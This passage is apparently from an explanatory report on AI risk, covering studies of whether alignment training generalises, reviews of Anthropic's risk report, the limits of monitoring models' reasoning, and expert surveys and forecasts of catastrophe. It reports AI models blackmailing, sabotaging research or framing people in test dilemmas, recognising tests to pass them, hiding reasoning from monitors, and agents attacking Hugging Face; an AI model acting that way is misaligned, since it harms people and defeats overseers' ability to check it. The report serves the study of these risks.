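### How far good training carries over

Engineers can't train a model on every situation it will face, so its good conduct has to carry over to new ones. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does, using fictional dilemmas in which an AI could reach its goal by blackmailing somebody, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. They trained an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, in several ways.

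| Training | Share of dilemmas in which the model misbehaved |
| --- | --- |
| No extra training | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| Similar examples, chosen and written so that the AI also reasons about its values | about 3% |
| Nearly three times as much of this material | about 1% |
| A much smaller set in which the AI advises a person who faces a dilemma | about 1% |

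Training on thousands of correct examples alone made surprisingly little difference. Explaining why some actions were better than others was much more effective. The last row is the most encouraging because training on giving advice carried over to the quite different situation of the model itself being tempted. This version of the model also did best on a separate, broader assessment of its conduct.

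A good test score can also be misleading. A later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, almost stopped blackmailing people after Anthropic trained it on dilemmas like those in the test, but it still misbehaved far more often than its successors in unfamiliar situations. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, so some of its good conduct may have belonged to a character rather than to the whole system. The advice training depended on a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of how it should behave. Without that step, the model misbehaved in 19% of the dilemmas.

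Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found another way to influence what carries over from training. They trained models on documents about the values the models should have before giving them examples of good behaviour. Two models that saw the same examples could end up with different values, depending on the documents. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's point that the same training examples can produce different aims, but it also counts against their pessimism, since the engineers had some control over which aims they got.

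The overall record is less encouraging. Lindsey (2026), writing for the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. His claims and those of Kutasov and colleagues could both be right, because it is much easier to show that some training carries over than to make all of it carry over.

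AI may speed up AI safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten known faults, such as deception and flattery. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. These methods also worked on larger models. This supports the hope that delaying AI development by a year or two would make it much safer. But the agents could improve their methods because each fault had a public test they could use to score them. Nobody has a reliable test for whether a superintelligence would turn against people, so it is much less clear that agents could make progress on preventing that.

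### Good conduct now and superintelligence later

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment as low. Its previous rating was "very low" (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) then reviewed the argument for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of alignment training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

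Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review, though it removed nothing. They agreed because the models were too weak to do much harm, and that reason matters more than the agreement because it will stop applying as the models improve. AI capable enough to deliver Amodei's century of medical progress will not be too weak to do much harm.

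METR later had much more access when it examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. That may be a responsible reason, but it means that competition limits outside checking even when a company invites reviewers in, and the public has to take METR's word for much of the argument.

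Perfect access would not settle the matter. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), an Anthropic researcher who posts as evhub considers most current models "pretty well aligned" but is still very worried about future ones. There are good reasons to hold both views. The behavior of a model that has no chance of taking power doesn't reveal what it would do if it had one, as MIRI argues. Anthropic's report also lists the possibility that abilities and tendencies change suddenly as models grow, which would make the behavior of today's models a poor guide to that of the next.

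Another difficulty is that models can recognise tests. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, and a dangerous model passes a safety test 90% of the time because it usually recognises the test, while a harmless model passes 99% of the time. A pass lowers the chance that a model is dangerous only from 10% to about 9%, whereas a failure raises it to about 53%. Under these assumptions, bad behaviour in a test is much more informative than good behaviour.

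Rare failures are also easy to miss. If a system misbehaved in 0.3% of cases, there would be about a one in twenty chance of seeing no failures in a thousand tests, but a million uses would include about 3,000. That rate might be tolerable when a failure means a rude message or even a break-in, but not if a single failure could be permanent.

The good conduct of present models is still some evidence for the optimists. If these models were consistently cruel or deceitful, few people would expect their successors to be kind, and the training results show that engineers have some influence over a model's values. But such evidence may be getting harder to collect by reading models' written reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is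 harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Lindsey's team is trying to get round this by translating a model's internal activity into words. Anthropic already uses monitors that draw on this work, but the team says they are not reliable enough to be the main defence. Laws and agreements could give researchers more time to improve the monitors and stop companies from relying on them too early, but they could not make the monitors work.

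## Surveys, forecasts and the sources of disagreement

Researchers can test today's models but not a future superintelligence, so numerical estimates of the danger usually come from experts. These estimates range from almost zero to near certainty, and a small change in the question can double the typical answer, so they are poor measurements of the risk. The experts' reasons are more useful because they suggest what evidence might change someone's mind.

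### AI researchers in 2023

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest published survey of AI researchers. The 2,778 respondents, who had recently published at leading AI venues, answered in October 2023, when ChatGPT had been out for less than a year. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. About 68% thought superhuman AI was more likely to turn out well than badly, though nearly half of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

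The wording of the question affected the estimates. Some respondents estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and their median answer was 5% and their mean 16%. Others estimated the chance that the same thing would happen because humans could not control AI, and their median was 10% and their mean 19%. The second set of estimates should not be higher, because losing control is only one of the ways in which AI could cause such an outcome. Naming a cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine.

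Forecasts of timing were just as unstable. The researchers gave AI a 50% chance of doing every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but a 50% chance of being able to take over every *occupation* only by 2116. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the experimenters asked. Graduates who were shown the odds of other rare events gave much lower estimates.

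Only 15% of the researchers who received the survey replied. If worried researchers were twice as likely to reply as the rest, they would make up 40% of respondents even if only 25% of the researchers surveyed were worried. Grace and colleagues described the survey vaguely in their invitations to avoid this problem, and they found no sign of a large bias when they checked for one.

Some critics think the extinction questions were too vague to be worth asking. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that the machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven regretted taking part because the survey did not specify how AI would cause extinction. Grace replies that it is important to know whether most researchers in the field are concerned. The survey establishes that the worry was common among them, but it is much weaker evidence that the true risk was near 5%. AI Impacts'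 *FAQ* mentions a further round in 2024, with results still to come.

### Forecasts of harm and benefit

Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose members include AI scientists, economists, and people from industry and policy. The institute also surveys the public and *superforecasters*, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions.

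In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters to imagine two courses that AI might take by 2030. In the slow one, AI remains a capable assistant. In the rapid one, AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers the dangers, and its *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers the benefits.

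| Median expert's forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy in 2100 (now 79) | 85 | 95 |

A catastrophe here means that AI directly causes the deaths of more than a tenth of the world's people within five years. This includes extinction, as well as a disaster that left seven billion survivors, but excludes a loss of human control that killed no one. The 10% in the table is therefore not comparable with the 10% that many researchers gave in 2023.

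The experts expect rapid progress to save over a million lives a year from three diseases and also to multiply the long-run risk of catastrophe by five. Someone who gave rapid progress a 30% chance and slow progress a 70% chance would get an overall risk of 4.4% from the experts' figures for 2100.

The rapid scenario resembles the "powerful AI" that Amodei describes, but these experts expect it to improve health much less than he does. He thinks it could raise the human lifespan to about 150 within a decade, while the median expert expects American life expectancy to reach 95 by the end of the century. Many forecasters also doubted that new treatments would help much against infectious disease in the near term, because poverty and weak health systems keep deaths high.

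Most groups also expected average life satisfaction worldwide to barely change. It was 5.44 out of 10 in 2025, and the typical forecast for 2040 was about 5.5 or 5.6 however fast AI advanced. Several forecasters pointed out that the 2008 financial crisis and COVID had hardly affected it. If they are right, AI could make people healthier and richer without making them much more satisfied with their lives.

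The public is less hopeful about AI than experts are. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 42% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters. But the public was also less likely to expect a serious accident or attack, giving a 35% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, while the median expert gave 62%. One explanation is that the public expects AI to matter less, for good or ill, and its forecasts of AI's overall importance were indeed lower.

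Specialists worry about more than extinction. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose, from a list of 24, the three kinds of risk that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks were chosen most often, by 26.8% of the experts, followed by the concentration of power, by 23.5%. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5%, so even the leading worries were far from a consensus.

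### Warnings from laboratory staff

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, replied that he shared the fear and put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years at more than 10% (Maxwell, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*). Hubinger considers the risk from current models low, but said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. In the same week OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution".

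Hubinger's estimate is far above the panel's. Even assuming rapid progress, the panel's median expert gave only a 5% chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity by 2050. But the panel finished answering in June, before OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that the public will treat a figure of 10% from someone in Hubinger's position as an expert estimate, though nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. He is right that the number is not a measurement. But words such as "low" and "serious" would express the same judgement less clearly, because one person might call a risk of one in ten low while another might call one in a million serious, and readers could not tell how much their estimates differed.

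Hubinger and his colleagues know more than outsiders about unreleased models, but they are not a neutral sample. People who already fear AI are more likely to choose to work in AI safety, which raises the field's average estimate of the risk. Others may leave because they are afraid, as Coxon did, or may play down the danger because they own shares in their employer. Coxon says many executives and senior researchers express more fear in private than in the press.

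Survey results can depend heavily on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a public event at Harvard gave an average estimate of 50.5% before the event began. The question was adapted from one on which AI researchers had averaged 16%. People who choose to attend such an event probably worry about AI more than most, but this may not explain the whole difference, because the organisers also changed the wording, offered ranges instead of asking for a number, and asked more than two years later.

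AI models' estimates vary less than those of human researchers. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models the 2023 question. The middle 90% of their estimates ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the human researchers. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating what people have written, including published surveys, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. More expensive models gave higher figures, but that doesn't show they understood the danger better. Because the models learned from much of the same material, their agreement adds little evidence to the human estimates.

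### How people expect to change

Some of these surveys covered how AI would change people themselves. On the institute's panel, 72.7% of experts thought AI would make people better at solving problems, and 58.3% thought it would make them better at difficult decisions. Only 36.9% of the public expected people to get better at difficult decisions, and slightly more expected them to get worse. About two thirds of each group expected people to become worse at forming meaningful relationships.

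Elon University found a similar mixture of hope and worry when it asked roughly 300 technology experts how AI would affect twelve human traits over the following decade (*Being Human in 2035*, 2025). The experts expected more harm than good for nine of the traits, including empathy and moral judgement, deep thinking, trust in shared values, mental well-being and sense of purpose. They were more hopeful about curiosity, decision-making and creativity.

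The university invited these experts rather than drawing them at random from a larger group. Their answers therefore cannot show what share of all experts, let alone of all people, would agree, and inviting 3,000 in the same way would not change that. A university that invites people known for writing about technology and society will hear from many who are known for their concerns about it. A differently chosen panel also expected better decisions and worse relationships, which is somewhat reassuring evidence that these findings do not just reflect who was invited.

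Neither survey supports the conclusion that basic motives will change. Most of the traits are abilities or states of mind rather than motives. Someone who spends every evening with a chatbot may become clumsy with other people but still want their affection as much as ever. That would be a serious loss, but it is compatible with the claim that human nature is fixed.

### How well forecasters have done

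Forecasters' record on AI is mixed, and their clearest mistake has been to expect progress too late. In 2023, the researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues thought AI would need about 27 years for an even chance of solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Three years later, AI helped prove one of these, the Riemann hypothesis. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or help to solve such a problem by 2040, which is only 4 percentage points a year if spread evenly.

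One surprise does not show that a forecaster is bad, but the panel has had others. In spring 2026 it predicted the longest software tasks, measured in human expert time, that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The best result when the survey opened was an hour and a half, and the median forecasts were between three and four hours. Before the survey closed, METR reported that Claude Mythos Preview had reached three hours and six minutes.

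A longer test began in 2022, when 169 superforecasters and specialists took part in a tournament on threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored them on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. The specialists feared AI more than the superforecasters did, but the two groups were about equally accurate overall, so the results give no strong reason to prefer either group's view. Both groups had thought it very unlikely that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, but it did.

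Experts can misjudge the speed of AI progress and still be right about its danger. But those who expect rapid progress to multiply the risk by five should become more worried if progress is faster than they expected. By their own forecasts, they should also expect people to live longer.

Reporting can also introduce mistakes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* needed correcting because it had treated panellists' predictions of one another's views as probabilities of events. Someone who expects a fifth of the panel to conclude that progress was rapid may put the probability of rapid progress close to zero rather than at 20%.

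### Where the arguments part

People may give different estimates because they disagree about facts, the future, how the world works or what matters. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tried to separate these causes by using AI models to analyse Lex Fridman podcast interviews from 2018 to March 2026. The models identified each guest's conclusions about AI and listed the premises behind them, including some unstated ones. They then compared opposing arguments to find *root* disagreements, which would remain if the two speakers settled everything else.

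On existential risk they found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions, and compared nearly every optimistic one with every pessimistic one.

| Subject | Share of root disagreements | Share of all premises |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What causes what | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| What will happen | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Present or past facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| What is desirable | 11.1% | 16.6% |

The rest concerned definitions. Speakers talked a lot about facts but disagreed about them relatively rarely. Forecasts made up a much larger share of the disagreements than of the arguments.

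Koçak and colleagues illustrate this with Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, thinks nobody can control a superintelligence permanently. LeCun argues that people overstate the catastrophic risks. He expects everyone to have a personal AI assistant that blocks manipulation by other AI systems, the way a filter blocks spam. He also expects breakthroughs to spread so fast through the industry that nobody keeps a decisive lead, and points out that people developed countermeasures to earlier technologies.

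Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. Such control would require the most complex software ever written to run for a hundred years or more without a single bug, even though the system would keep rewriting itself and could store parts of its code elsewhere. Nobody has maintained complex software that perfectly, and an error that caused human extinction could not be corrected.

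Both men regard extinction as unacceptable. Koçak and colleagues trace their dispute to three questions:

1. Will AI's abilities grow gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace?
2. Can a large number of good AI systems make a catastrophic failure recoverable?
3. Does the history of countermeasures tell us anything about disasters from which nobody can recover?

Evidence can bear on all three. AI's hacking ability jumped within about seven months in 2026, which is some evidence against LeCun's view on the first. The second depends partly on whether guard systems built by similar methods fail together, which researchers could test on today's models. On the third, Yampolskiy seems to be right, because in the past people developed countermeasures after attacks they survived.

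But Yampolskiy's conclusion is also weaker than it sounds. He argues that nobody can *guarantee* permanent safety, which is compatible with LeCun's claim, which is only that the risks are manageable. Humanity could have a good chance of lasting survival even if its software has bugs, provided that the yearly risk of a fatal failure keeps falling fast enough.

The study has other limits. One podcast host chose the guests, and he favours scientific and technical subjects, so the guests may include few people who object to AI on moral grounds. Speakers also leave values unstated more often than facts. The study used models to fill in what was missing, but they could have missed some conflicts or invented others. Values do appear in the podcast's debates about AI companions. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion app Replika, cites evidence that such products reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist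 Andrew Huberman does not dispute that evidence, but he doubts that comfort from a machine is the same good as comfort from a person.

An earlier project was better suited to revealing hidden values. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute had 22 people who disagreed about the danger work through their differences over about two months in 2023. The concerned group, all specialists, put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Neither group moved much towards the other.

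The participants also looked for questions that would be answered before 2030 and could change their minds. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would conclude that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. They expected the answer to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only about one point. Koçak and colleagues take the project as support for their own finding, since months of discussion also traced the disagreement to forecasts and causal beliefs rather than moral conflict. The project also suggests that evidence may not settle a disagreement soon, even if the disagreement is factual.

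The two groups' forecasts were much closer for the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being in that time. These forecasts covered a broader set of harms as well as a longer period, so the closer figures don't show that the groups disagreed only about timing. Many of the sceptics evidently expected AI to bring dangerous changes, but more slowly or in a form other than extinction this century.

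Values matter more when people have to decide what to do. Bostrom and Häggström could agree that superintelligence had a 10% chance of killing everyone and still disagree about building it, because Häggström wants most of the world's population to consent first. A survey that asked them only for a probability would not record that disagreement.
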